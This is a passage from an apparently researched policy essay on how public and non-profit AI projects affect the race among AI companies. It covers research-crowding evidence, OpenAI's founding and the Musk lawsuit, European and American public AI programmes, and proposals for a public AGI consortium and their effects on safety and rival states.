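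A public programme that raised university patents and PhD graduates by the same percentage would leave companies' research spending almost unchanged, because the two effects nearly cancel out. The effects are hard to separate because the same universities produce both the patents and the graduates. When Arora and colleagues estimated each effect on company patents without allowing for the other, the estimate was about half to two thirds as large as when they allowed for both.

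#### Why companies cut back

University research might lead a company to do less research of its own either by giving it a cheap source of inventions, which would be good for the company, or by helping its competitors. Arora and colleagues tried to tell these explanations apart using companies' stock market values. If companies were mostly benefiting from cheap inventions, their value should rise when universities patent more. But 10% more university patents lowered a company's market value, relative to its assets, by about 2%.

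The competitors are probably start-ups that turn university inventions into products. The study covers only listed companies, so it doesn't show whether private research fell overall or moved from large companies to small ones. Azoulay and colleagues counted patents by private biotechnology companies of all kinds, which may partly explain why they found a gain. Whether research fell or moved matters for a race, because a public project could weaken the leading companies and still increase the number of teams.

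Companies at the front of their field seem to cut back less. For the tenth of companies with the most novel patents in a given year, the fall in patenting disappears. Some of this result comes from the method, which uses patents both to identify the leaders and to measure their output. But leading companies also reduced their scientific publishing less than others did, and this problem affects that finding less.

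The estimates also differ by industry, though they are rough. University patents reduced patenting in computing and software but had almost no effect in electronics and semiconductors.

These figures come from the 2023 draft. *Management Science* has since accepted a revised version, *The Effect of University Science on Corporate Innovation* (Tulane University, *Research Notes*, April 2026). The revision still finds that PhD graduates increase companies' innovation and that university patents replace some of it. It puts more emphasis on the differences between companies, and finds that university papers help companies in the life sciences and those near the front of their field more than others.

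Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America*, found that in the past, large American companies were especially likely to start doing research in fields where the country's universities lagged behind. This fits the idea that public and private research can replace each other, although the companies may have chosen those fields for their commercial value.

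### When specialists are scarce

Most research spending goes on salaries, and new scientists take years to train, so a sudden rise in public funding may go largely to higher pay. Goolsbee (1998) tested this in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* by comparing government research spending with the pay of American scientists and engineers.

Pay rose most for specialists connected with defence, such as physicists and aeronautical engineers. Mining, civil and chemical engineers did little defence work and got no such increase, according to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999), which gives the study period as 1968 to 1994. General economic growth is therefore unlikely to explain the result. However, governments often buy more weapons when they spend more on defence research, and weapons factories need the same engineers, so research money may not account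 for the whole increase.

Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how much research a government gets for its money could be 30% to 50% too high. If that also applied to the study by Moretti and colleagues, the 5% to 6% increase in private spending they found would mean only about 4% more research. Companies with no government money also lose out. Goolsbee gave the example of computer makers, which had to pay more for electrical engineers.

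#### A public project that hires one specialist in ten

Suppose a field has 1,000 equally good specialists, all working for companies, and nobody new can join for two years. If a public project hires 100 of them, the companies do 10% less work, however much they spend.

The project has to offer higher pay to attract these people, and the companies have to raise pay to keep the rest. How far pay rises depends on how readily companies give up staff as staff become more expensive. The table gives three possibilities.

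| Fall in companies' demand for staff when pay rises by 1% | New salary | Companies' total payroll | Private work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $247,000 | $222 million (up 11%) | Down 10% |
| 1% | $222,000 | $200 million (unchanged) | Down 10% |
| 2% | $211,000 | $190 million (down 5%) | Down 10% |

In the first row, the government spends about $25 million on its specialists and the companies spend $22 million more than before. An economist who looked only at spending would report strong crowding in, even though the companies were doing a tenth less research. We should expect this in a close race, where companies badly want to keep their staff.

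A public project's effect on when the technology arrives depends on what the project does with the people it hires. Suppose two companies each have a success rate of 0.10 a year, which makes the expected wait five years. If the public project hires a tenth of each company's staff, and success rates are proportional to staff, each company's rate falls to 0.09. A public team that is just as productive adds 0.02, so the expected wait remains five years. If the team is half as productive, the technology arrives about three months later on average. If it works on something else, the average delay is nearly seven months, though published results that made the companies' remaining specialists about 11% more productive would offset it.

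Companies would lose less than this if they already had more specialists than they could use well. In that case, a new team with its own ideas might achieve more with the same people and bring the date forward.

Private work also falls less if higher pay attracts new people. If each 1% rise in pay attracts 0.5% more specialists, private work in the first row of the table falls by about 5% instead of 10% once the newcomers are trained.

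A leading company could also deliberately worsen the shortage of researchers. *Defensive Hiring* argues that established companies recruit researchers partly to raise the wages potential competitors must pay, and that this works best when researchers are scarce and the company has a lot to protect. A public laboratory would be an easy target if government pay scales kept it from matching the companies' offers.

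Training more specialists would avoid much of this problem. Dugoua (2025), in *How Does Government Funding Fuel Scientists*, suggests that education may be a more direct policy than subsidising research, and the results for PhD graduates support this.

### When the public team wants the same result

Moretti and colleagues found that defence contracts increased private research, but this is weak evidence about the effect of a public laboratory that competes with companies and gives them no money.

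University patents are a better guide, but universities usually license their inventions and may give a start-up exclusive rights. If a public team gives its invention away, no company has exclusive rights to it. That could hurt companies more, because anyone can sell the invention, or help them more, because they can use it without a licence. Arora and colleagues estimated the effects of patented inventions and of published papers, but not of working inventions that are free to all.

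An average can also hide what happens in a winner-take-all race. Suppose a government expands its research in twenty fields. In nineteen of them, companies use the results and do 5% more research. In the twentieth, the public team is about to win the whole prize, and companies cut their research by 40%. If the fields are the same size, private research rises by 2.75% on average, and a study of all twenty would report crowding in.

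None of these studies measured when a particular technology arrived. Azoulay and colleagues counted patents, for example, but extra patents could mean that a drug reached patients sooner or only that companies had protected more versions of it.

The evidence about openness is better. *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023) studied sudden cuts in federal funding for particular fields of university research. Researchers who lost money published less and patented more, and private sponsors replaced part of the funding. Steady public money therefore seems to keep university research more open.

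Companies may become more secretive in response to a public rival. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021), in *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, examined 800,000 scientific papers by companies and the patents that cited them. Companies did more research when they used it in their own inventions, and less when their rivals used it. A public team that built on a company's papers would be another such rival, and if it published its improvements, the company's other competitors could use those too.

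## Public and non-profit entrants in the AI race so far

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and several AI researchers founded OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015, partly because they did not want Google to build AGI first. Private donors funded it, and no government had a say in how it worked. Its history is therefore better evidence about the desire to stop a rival from winning than about public funding. Governments have since started their own AI projects, but most are small or very new, and some don't compete with the leading companies.

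### A counterweight to Google

Google bought DeepMind, a British AI laboratory, in 2014. In May 2015, Altman emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". He hoped to attract many of the world's top 50 or so researchers with start-up-style pay, while a non-profit held the technology for the world, according to a longer extract in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

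Altman assumed AI would arrive anyway and was trying to change who won the race. That reasoning leaves out the risks that a new team may make AI arrive sooner and may lead the other teams to take less care.

In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) promised to share any patents and encourage its researchers to publish. The original text, reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), also said that AI should be spread as widely "as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's website reads "as possible". A month before the launch, Altman proposed requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, according to an email OpenAI later published.

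The statement also said that donors had committed $1 billion, though OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk wanted a much larger figure to avoid "sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. As a non-profit, OpenAI eventually raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others, together roughly an eighth of the announced sum. The announcement may still have helped OpenAI recruit, since a researcher deciding whether to leave Google would want to know that the new laboratory could last.

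OpenAI competed with Google for staff from the start. Musk and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, both tried to recruit Ilya Sutskever, a leading researcher at Google. Musk called it one of his toughest recruiting battles and thought winning it was essential to OpenAI's success, according to Fortune (2023).

Musk was also very hostile to DeepMind. In 2016 he wrote that the company was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship" (Tom's Hardware, *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016*). In Armstrong and colleagues' model, enmity this strong makes a race more dangerous once the hostile team gets close to the leader.

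Nando de Freitas, who worked at DeepMind at the time, called most of the emails' claims about the company rubbish. According to The Decoder, he said DeepMind had opened its laboratories to Musk and others, who "abused our openness". De Freitas was defending his former employer, but if he is right, OpenAI's founders entered the race partly because they had misjudged their rival.

### What followed

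Donations soon proved too small. In 2018, Musk told OpenAI's leaders that they needed billions of dollars a year "immediately or forget it". In 2019 they set up a subsidiary that could pay investors a limited profit, and Microsoft put in $1 billion. OpenAI removed the limit in 2025.

OpenAI also became less open, as its founders had expected. In January 2016, Sutskever told the other founders that it would make sense to be "less open" as they got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed. In 2020, OpenAI sold access to its language model GPT-3 without publishing the model. In 2023, it released GPT-4 with almost no information about how it had built the model, citing competition as well as safety.

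In October 2022 Altman told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded", according to an email quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). Giving away an old product costs a leader little, but it shrinks the prize for newcomers who had hoped to sell something similar. A free public model could hurt small companies in the same way, while the leaders keep selling something better. However, the email is evidence only of what Altman believed, and OpenAI did not release such a model until 2025.

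OpenAI almost certainly made chatbots available to the public sooner. Google had demonstrated one in 2021 but kept it from general release. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google announced a competitor less than ten weeks later. Google also became more secretive. The Washington Post reported in May 2023 that Google had told its AI researchers to hold back papers until it had turned the work into products.

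OpenAI's effect on the pace of the underlying research is less clear. Google researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind both companies' language models, in 2017. Google might have developed it about as fast without a rival, though it would have had less reason to spend so much. By the time OpenAI released ChatGPT, it had a profit-making subsidiary and a rich corporate partner. The non-profit had brought the team together, but investors paid for most of the work that Google reacted to.

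The number of rivals grew too. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Musk founded xAI in 2023, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. Some of these people would probably have started AI companies anyway. But OpenAI gave them experience and showed investors what a new laboratory could achieve, so an organization meant to balance one powerful company produced several more competitors.

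#### The lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, arguing that Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman had abandoned the company's charitable mission and profited from doing so, which they denied. On 18 May 2026, nine jurors unanimously decided in less than two hours that he had sued too late, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge agreed and dismissed the case, Michigan Public (2026) reported.

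The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. Fortune (2026) reported that the time limit was three years and that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. Donors to a non-profit may find such promises hard to enforce, especially if its purpose changes gradually and nobody can say exactly when the breach happened.

### What governments have built and promised

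The table lists six public AI projects. A GPU is the type of chip that most AI developers use, and one GPU hour is one chip running for an hour.

| Project | Purpose | Money | Computing power | Release policy | Stage in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | A large model that researchers can study | Computing grant worth about €3 million | About 1.1 million GPU hours | Open, with some uses banned | Released in 2022 |
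| Apertus | An open Swiss model for many languages | About CHF 20 million for the wider programme | About 6 million GPU hours | Open, including training methods | Released in 2025 |
| EUROPA | A frontier model in the EU's 24 official languages | No figure announced | European infrastructure, no amount announced | Open | Winner chosen in June 2026 |
| Next Frontier AI | Up to three new AI companies | €125 million | 24 months of computing for ten teams | Commercial products | First phase due to end in 2028 |
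| Genesis Mission | Faster scientific research | Over $5 billion | US national laboratories' supercomputers | Energy Department sets ownership and licensing rules | 278 projects selected |
| European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) | New kinds of AI | Over €1 billion | 100 million GPU hours a year | Open research | Due to open in the second quarter of 2027 |

#### BLOOM, Apertus and EUROPA

More than a thousand researchers, mostly volunteers, worked on the language model BLOOM. They trained it on a French public supercomputer, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, coordinated the work. BLOOM had 176 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3. But GPT-3 had come out two years earlier and generally did better on tests in English.

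Two Swiss universities and the country's supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model, in September 2025. They trained its larger version, which has 70 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. Meta had released a model of the same size, trained on about as much text, seventeen months earlier. More advanced models already existed then, so Apertus was more than seventeen months behind the leaders.

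Both teams set out to build a model whose data and training methods outsiders could examine, not to win a race. Apertus still offers this, even though commercial models are more capable.

EUROPA has a more competitive goal. According to the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026), its model should perform at the forefront of global AI. The Commission invited proposals in February 2026 for a model with more than 400 billion parameters, and in June it chose a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn. The number of parameters is a poor guide to performance, since BLOOM had slightly more than GPT-3 and was less capable. The announcement also gave no budget, so it is hard to judge whether the consortium can reach its goal.

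#### Paying other people to use or build AI

Germany's innovation agency, SPRIND, wants to create new private competitors. It planned to fund ten teams from July 2026, and in autumn 2028 up to three winners would try to raise €1 billion each, according to SPRIND's *Leapfrogging Our Way to European Sovereignty in AI* (2025). SPRIND hopes to leapfrog to whatever comes after language models, and says it is not entering the current race to build them.

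The €125 million averages €12.5 million per team, which is too little to train a leading model but may be enough to test a new idea. In Howell's study of energy grants, small awards that paid for a prototype helped companies raise private money, which gives some reason for optimism. An AI prototype may convince investors less easily if the idea works only at a much larger scale. If SPRIND succeeds, it will affect the race mainly by adding up to three companies.

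The American government has committed more money, mostly to using AI. By July 2026, federal agencies had put over $5 billion into the Genesis Mission, which the Energy Department leads, and had chosen 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). The department signed agreements with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies in December 2025. These companies have more to gain from the Genesis Mission as a customer than to fear from it as a competitor, so it probably encourages private development, as public purchasing tends to.

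#### The European Future AI Initiative

EFAI comes closest to a public team that could compete with the companies. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the laboratory in December 2026. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), a summary written by AI, describes it as a non-profit that will do open research on new designs, such as models of the physical world.

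According to Le Fil IA, the laboratory should get 100 million GPU hours a year, enough to keep about 11,400 chips running constantly or to train the larger version of Apertus about sixteen times. One of the EU's planned "gigafactories", computing centres with at least 100,000 advanced chips each, could supply about nine times as much. Companies can now bid to build these centres.

Private partners have pledged €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). If this money is part of the €1 billion, most of the cash is private and the governments are mainly contributing time on public computers. EFAI may then depend on its partners the way OpenAI came to depend on Microsoft, though as a non-profit it can't offer them a share of its profits.

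*Frontier AI initiative*, a paper from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, projected that the initiative would launch in the first quarter of 2026, but it did not launch until December. The paper also estimated that the cost of developing a frontier model was growing 3.5-fold every year. At that rate, the cost would have more than doubled between the end of March and December. A laboratory looking for a different kind of AI does not need to match the companies' spending, but it still has to find one before they do.

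CFG hopes a non-profit laboratory will escape the commercial pressure to "release or perish". The laboratory would take on risky research and hand promising projects to new companies once private investors were willing to fund them. That may protect its researchers from the race, but each company it creates would add a competitor. CFG also plans for the laboratory to offer competitive salaries. If good researchers are scarce, European start-ups may lose more staff to it than the leading American companies, which can pay more.

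### Is it a race to win?

Politicians often describe these projects as part of a race. At the close of the Paris conference where EFAI was launched, French President Emmanuel Macron said that Europe could win the AI race and that "we want to win this race", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. In his order creating the Genesis Mission, President Trump also described a race for global technological dominance and compared the effort to the Manhattan Project.

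In practice, European officials worry more about depending on foreign companies than about finishing first. *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) describes their fear that the United States or China could cut off access to AI or use it as a weapon. A European model that came second would still ease this fear if it was good enough for hospitals, factories and armies to use. A government that mainly wants to reduce its dependence has less reason to skip safety checks than one that thinks only the winner gets anything. Macron's language, however, suggests that he wants to win, and a laboratory whose funders expect it to win may find it hard to take its time.

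Europe's announcement may also worry other governments less than Japan's Fifth Generation project did, because the Europeans are openly trying to catch up.

### Public and private budgets

Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in its initial public offering in November 2026, the Associated Press reported. The table compares this with the larger of the public sums, with euros converted at $1.14.

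| Public programme | Amount | Share of Anthropic's sale |
|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories, public money on offer | $11.4 billion | 14% |
| Genesis Mission | $5 billion | 6% |
| EFAI, public and private money | $1.1 billion | 1.4% |
| Next Frontier AI | $0.14 billion | 0.2% |

These sums pay for different things. Anthropic will need much of its money to serve customers, and the public programmes will spend theirs over several years. EFAI's figure may also leave out its free computing time, which would be worth $200 million a year, or $1 billion over five years, at an assumed price of $2 per GPU hour. Even with that included, EFAI's total would be under 3% of what one company raised in a single sale.

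In the genome race, public laboratories had far more money relative to their private competitor than they do in AI. In early 1999, the main American and British funders gave or planned to give them roughly $200 million for about a year's work, which matched the lower estimate of Celera's total starting funds. The public project could therefore threaten to finish first. No public AI laboratory can yet threaten to beat the companies by doing the same work on a larger scale.

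#### Counting the same money twice

The public totals may also exaggerate how much governments are adding. Open Future's *Private Investors are Steering Europe’s AI Race* (2026) accuses the European Commission of announcing large sums made up of money it has already committed. In April 2026, for example, the Commission advertised €1 billion for the use of AI. Most of this came from two existing EU programmes, and in 2018 the Commission had already set a goal of investing at least that much every year. Open Future accepts that moving money within these programmes can still matter, because it changes what the money pays for.

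Open Future makes a similar criticism of InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion that the European Commission (2025) compared to "a CERN for AI", referring to the physics laboratory near Geneva. Private investors pledged about €150 billion of this. Venture capital for European AI companies was already growing, from just over $10 billion in 2024 to about $17.5 billion in 2025, so investors might have spent much of the pledged money anyway.

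The investors also made their pledge conditional on simpler AI rules. If lawmakers relaxed safety requirements to secure the pledge, a public spending programme could make companies less careful even if it built no models.

Promised money can also be slow to arrive. The EU hopes its €10 billion for gigafactories will attract another €20 billion from companies. When bidding opened in July 2026, only about €1 billion had been committed, according to Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (2026).

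### Have the companies responded?

There is no clear sign that any leading AI developer has changed its release dates, spending or openness because of a government project. Meta gave researchers a model about the size of BLOOM in May 2022, two months before BLOOM came out, but the timing alone doesn't show that Meta was reacting to a public rival. Meta said it wanted more people to be able to study such models.

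Companies respond to open competitors whose models are nearly as capable as their own. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a private Chinese company, released a powerful reasoning model that anyone could download. Within two weeks, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been on the wrong side of history about openness, and in August it released its first open language models since 2019. Apertus, a publicly funded Swiss model, came out a month later and was fully open, but it did not threaten OpenAI's business.

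The closest thing to a private response in Europe came at the Paris conference, where eight large companies, including the AI developer Mistral and the chip-equipment maker ASML, promised to work together on AI projects. Another 80 companies presented about 30 projects worth more than €3 billion. The governments that organised the event may have encouraged some of this spending, but companies also save existing plans for such occasions. These announcements don't show that developers in the United States or China are spending more.

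The small size of the public projects is enough to explain the lack of a response. Suppose two companies each have a success rate of 0.10 a year, as in the example based on Loury's model. Adding a public team with 2% of one company's rate shortens the expected wait from five years to about 4.95, a difference of 18 days. The companies would have almost no reason to change their plans. A public team with a much better idea could have a larger effect than its budget suggests, which is what SPRIND and EFAI hope for.

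It is also too early to judge EFAI, EUROPA or the teams that SPRIND funds. So far, the companies have influenced public efforts more than the reverse. Their progress has persuaded governments to spend more, much as Celera's launch did in 1998.

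## Arguments about a public AGI consortium

No public AI laboratory is yet large enough to change what the leading companies do, but several researchers have proposed projects that might be large enough. A public AGI consortium is a project that one or more governments would fund to build AGI for public purposes. Depending on its design, it could add a team to the race or remove almost all the existing teams.

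A public AGI consortium is usually called "CERN for AI", a name that leaves much of its design open. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, lists the open questions, including the project's goals, its member countries, its legal form, and whether it would replace other AI development or run beside it. He supports the idea but warns that different choices could lead to very different outcomes.

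### Four designs

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, proposes a European laboratory that would run in parallel with private companies, which could carry on as before. It would have €30 billion to €35 billion for its first three years, at least thirty times EFAI's starting funds. The laboratory would study how to make AI reliable, scale up promising methods, develop applications and work on hardware. Its first members would be European countries and trusted partners such as Canada. The laboratory is partly meant to help Europe catch up, and the proposal cites a $100 billion American data-centre plan as a reason to build more in Europe.

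An American commission on relations with China made a more aggressive proposal in 2024. Its top recommendation to Congress was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as Berg and Ho (2025) report in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* They assume that the program would pool the computing power of American companies, which would make it a consolidated project.

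Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, would go further and give one international institution a monopoly. Member countries would ban everyone else from training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs. Berg and Ho estimate that training GPT-4 took about twenty times that many, and xAI's Grok 3 about four hundred times. *Taking control* (2023) backs the same plan and argues that the ban would let MAGIC do its research without getting caught in a race. Hausenloy and colleagues don't discuss whether governments would agree to the plan.

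In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests leaving the work to private companies in which people and governments all over the world could buy shares. The host government would regulate the companies and promise not to seize them. There could be several companies or a single favoured one, and Bostrom does not say which is better. He thinks the industry already roughly fits this model. Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in November 2026 brought the industry a little closer to it.

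| Proposal | Private rivals | Who gets the results | Number of teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN for AI | Free to continue | Outside researchers share some of the work; the rest stays in-house | One more |
| American Manhattan-style project | Lose their computing power to the project | Probably the US government | Fewer in America, the same abroad |
| MAGIC | Banned above a limit | Member countries, after safety checks | One, if the ban works |
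| Open global investment | Continue, or give way to one company | Customers and shareholders | Unchanged or fewer |

### Would there be fewer rivals?

Supporters of a consortium often expect it to calm the race by reducing the number of teams. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, having fewer teams usually makes a race safer. But the European laboratory would add a team, and an American merger would leave the Chinese developers in the race.

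An international project can still face rivals. Bostrom gives the example of Intelsat, which many countries formed to build a shared satellite network. The Soviet Union and other socialist countries set up a competitor, Intersputnik, and several countries launched satellite systems of their own.

MAGIC would avoid this with its ban, which it would enforce through cloud-computing companies and controls on advanced chips. Hausenloy and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could assemble enough chips to train a leading model, which is few enough to monitor. Monitoring will become harder once better methods let developers train equally capable models with less computing power, so Hausenloy and colleagues suggest gradually lowering the computing limit above which the ban applies. Each reduction would extend the ban to more organisations, including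 some with harmless projects.

This problem has already appeared. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of these models advanced the frontier with less than a quarter of Berg and Ho's figure for Grok 3, an older model. They would still have exceeded MAGIC's limit, but a fixed limit would allow increasingly capable models over time.

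### Would the prize be smaller?

Reducing the profit from winning the race should weaken companies' motive to race more than governments'. A government that fears a rival's army isn't competing for sales, so a free chatbot will not reassure it.

Bostrom proposes letting rival countries own part of the leading company, which he expects would make them slightly less desperate. The safety model also suggests a small effect. Suppose a fully hostile country is 0.2 behind the leader, which can then maintain a safety level of only 0.2. If the country owns 20% of the leading company, the highest share in Bostrom's example, and cares only about profit, it still gets a fifth of the prize when it loses. The leader's safety level then rises to 0.25. A country that cares about military power would be less reassured, especially since Bostrom accepts that the American government might stop the company from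 selling its best systems abroad.

MAGIC would make its members a much better offer by sharing its benefits equally among them. But countries that stayed out would have more to fear from its success, because it would deny them advanced chips. Almost everyone would have more to fear from the success of a national project. Bostrom points out that 95.8% of the world's people live outside the United States and would have no stake in a project that the US government owned.

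### Would there be more time for safety?

Brundage argues that a project far ahead of its rivals could slow down whenever it needed to, and that small competitors would be less dangerous because they couldn't catch up even by ignoring safety completely. Forethought concludes that speeding up American development might reduce racing, since a country with a longer lead can slow down later without being overtaken.

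This depends on how the other side reacts. Suppose American companies would build AGI in 60 months and a Chinese project in 72. The Americans could pause for up to 12 months just before finishing and still come first. Now suppose the American companies merge and finish 12 months sooner. The table shows the result for three possible Chinese responses. All figures are invented for illustration.

| Situation | Months until the US could finish | Months until China finishes | Longest safe pause |
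|---|---|---|---|
| Separate American companies | 60 | 72 | 12 months |
| Merger, no Chinese response | 48 | 72 | 24 months |
| Merger, China speeds up by 8 months | 48 | 64 | 16 months |
| Merger, China speeds up by 16 months | 48 | 56 | 8 months |

The merger never increases the total time before both countries have AGI. At best, it leaves the total at 72 months and lets researchers spend more of it working with a nearly finished system. That could be worthwhile if, as Forethought thinks, safety work is most valuable when AI has reached human level but is not yet superintelligent (far more capable than people at almost everything). In the third row, researchers gain four months of this valuable time but lose eight months overall. In the last row, they lose time on both measures.

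The lead is also useless if nobody uses it for safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that the United States should stay ahead so that it can "cash in" part of its lead when safety requires it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that the Trump administration wants global dominance in AI and has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would have the right goals. Forethought raises a problem that doesn't depend on who is president: a government that merged its AI companies to beat China would find it politically hard to stop just before winning.

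Two of the proposals try to address this by scheduling safety work first. Brundage's consortium would build secure data centres, then develop safety methods, and only then combine its members' resources to make AI more capable. MAGIC would begin with systems no more capable than existing ones and expand only after proving them safe. Such a schedule is easy to keep while the project is well ahead, but Brundage admits that the consortium could wait only as long as outside developers allowed.

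Theft could also shorten the lead. Forethought expects a single project to be harder to steal from but more tempting to attack, and can't say which effect matters more.

### How much sooner could a merged project finish?

A merged project would probably train a very large model sooner than separate companies would. Epoch AI's earlier study, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, found that the data centres companies were discussing for 2030 could support training runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ operations. In July 2025, Berg and Ho estimated that an American national project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 needed, by the end of 2027. This would be roughly two years ahead of schedule.

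Berg and Ho estimated the size of the training run in two ways and reached similar figures. In the first, the government spends the same share of national income as it spent on NASA at the height of the Apollo programme, or about $244 billion a year for three years. If chips keep improving at their usual rate, that would pay for a 100-day training run of 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. In the second, the project takes over most of the AI chips in the country, whose number Berg and Ho projected from Nvidia's sales. These chips would be equivalent to about 27 million Nvidia H100s, enough for 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days.

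The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho think the government could supply this by giving the project first claim on new gas-fired power stations.

Much of the speedup would come from extra spending and political priority. Pooling existing computing power, with little other help, would give the largest project four to five times as much as it had before. That equals about one year of growth, since the computing power used in the biggest training runs was growing about fourfold a year.

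The gain would probably be smaller. Berg and Ho assumed ample money and political support, and they note that developers run many smaller tests before a huge training run, and that these tests take time no matter how many chips are available. The project's demand for chips would raise their price, and a war over Taiwan, where many of them are made, could cut off the supply. The United States has not begun a project on this scale, so the 2027 date can no longer be met.

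The estimate is also for the date of a training run, not the date of AGI. Kaplan says most of the recent growth in what models can do has come from better methods rather than extra computing power. If computing power grows fourfold each year and better methods make it six times as effective each year, models improve as if computing power were growing 24-fold a year. At that rate, a one-time four- to fivefold increase in computing power is equivalent to about half a year of progress.

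Pooling could improve the methods too. Brundage notes that companies are often surprised by each other's results, which suggests that each has secrets the others could use. But Forethought expects a merged project to be more bureaucratic and to try fewer ideas. A reasonable guess is that pooling alone would save six months to a year, though a badly run project could easily lose that much time.

The European proposal is too small to have an effect like this. Its budget would be at most about $40 billion, half of what Anthropic raised in a single share sale. Petropoulos and colleagues reply that the Chinese company DeepSeek did well with relatively few resources, so the richest developer won't necessarily win. Their laboratory might speed up the technology by finding a better method, but not by outspending the companies.

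### What would other countries do?

A national project could provoke the rival it was meant to beat into racing. Rendall and colleagues see little public evidence that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. The American government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has repeatedly relaxed its limits on selling advanced chips to China. But China might feel forced to compete if it believed the United States was racing. Japan's Fifth Generation project provoked larger foreign programmes, even though it had no military purpose and a much smaller budget than a national AGI project would have.

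Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect a more violent response. They imagine the project as a compound in the American desert, easily visible to satellites. China would fear both an American monopoly on superintelligence and an American accident, so it would try to stop the project. It could begin by spying, then secretly damage the training run, attack the computers or power supply, and finally bomb the data centres. They argue the threat of such sabotage already deters any country from seeking a monopoly, much as the threat of retaliation deters nuclear war.

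If they are right, a Manhattan-style project might delay superintelligence, because its enemies would keep sabotaging it. This would be a dangerous and uncertain way to slow a race. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either government would attack a nuclear power over work that looked harmless, but they think an attack becomes more likely if one side's AI is visibly improving itself very fast.

Supporters of a national project believe that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that, if so, rivals have every reason to stop that country. It could avoid this danger only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project, or thought they could win. But rivals who did not understand the stakes would not be racing, and it is implausible that they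 would not know about so large a project. If they thought they could win, the race would be too close to leave any time for safety.

Spying creates a similar dilemma. If rivals can steal the project's results, it won't stay ahead for long, but if they can't, they have more reason to attack. Real security would probably fall somewhere in between, so the dilemma may be less stark. The whole argument applies only to projects that seem likely to produce a decisive advantage. China would have much less to fear from a European laboratory that is trying to catch up, or from any project if AI improves gradually enough for others to keep pace.

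#### Could rivals agree to hold back?

Katzke and Futerman think countries could avoid a race, because each would prefer that nobody raced. They call this a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because each side wants to race only if it expects the other to.

A table of payoffs illustrates this, although two of its numbers are swapped. Corrected to match the explanation, the table gives a country 10 if both sides hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if only the other side races. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that the other side will too. That threshold depends on how much the country values racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the threshold would rise to 50%, and if it were worth more than 10, the country would always want to race.

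A public consortium that included China and shared its results would make winning alone less attractive, and inspectors could make each side more confident that the other was holding back. A consortium of Western countries could have the opposite effects, even if it called itself a CERN and did civilian work. Brundage wants the United States to lead his version and close allies to join early, but he thinks the question of Chinese membership can't wait long. Bostrom thinks a joint project that replaces the American and Chinese efforts is a remote possibility at present.

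### Who would control it?

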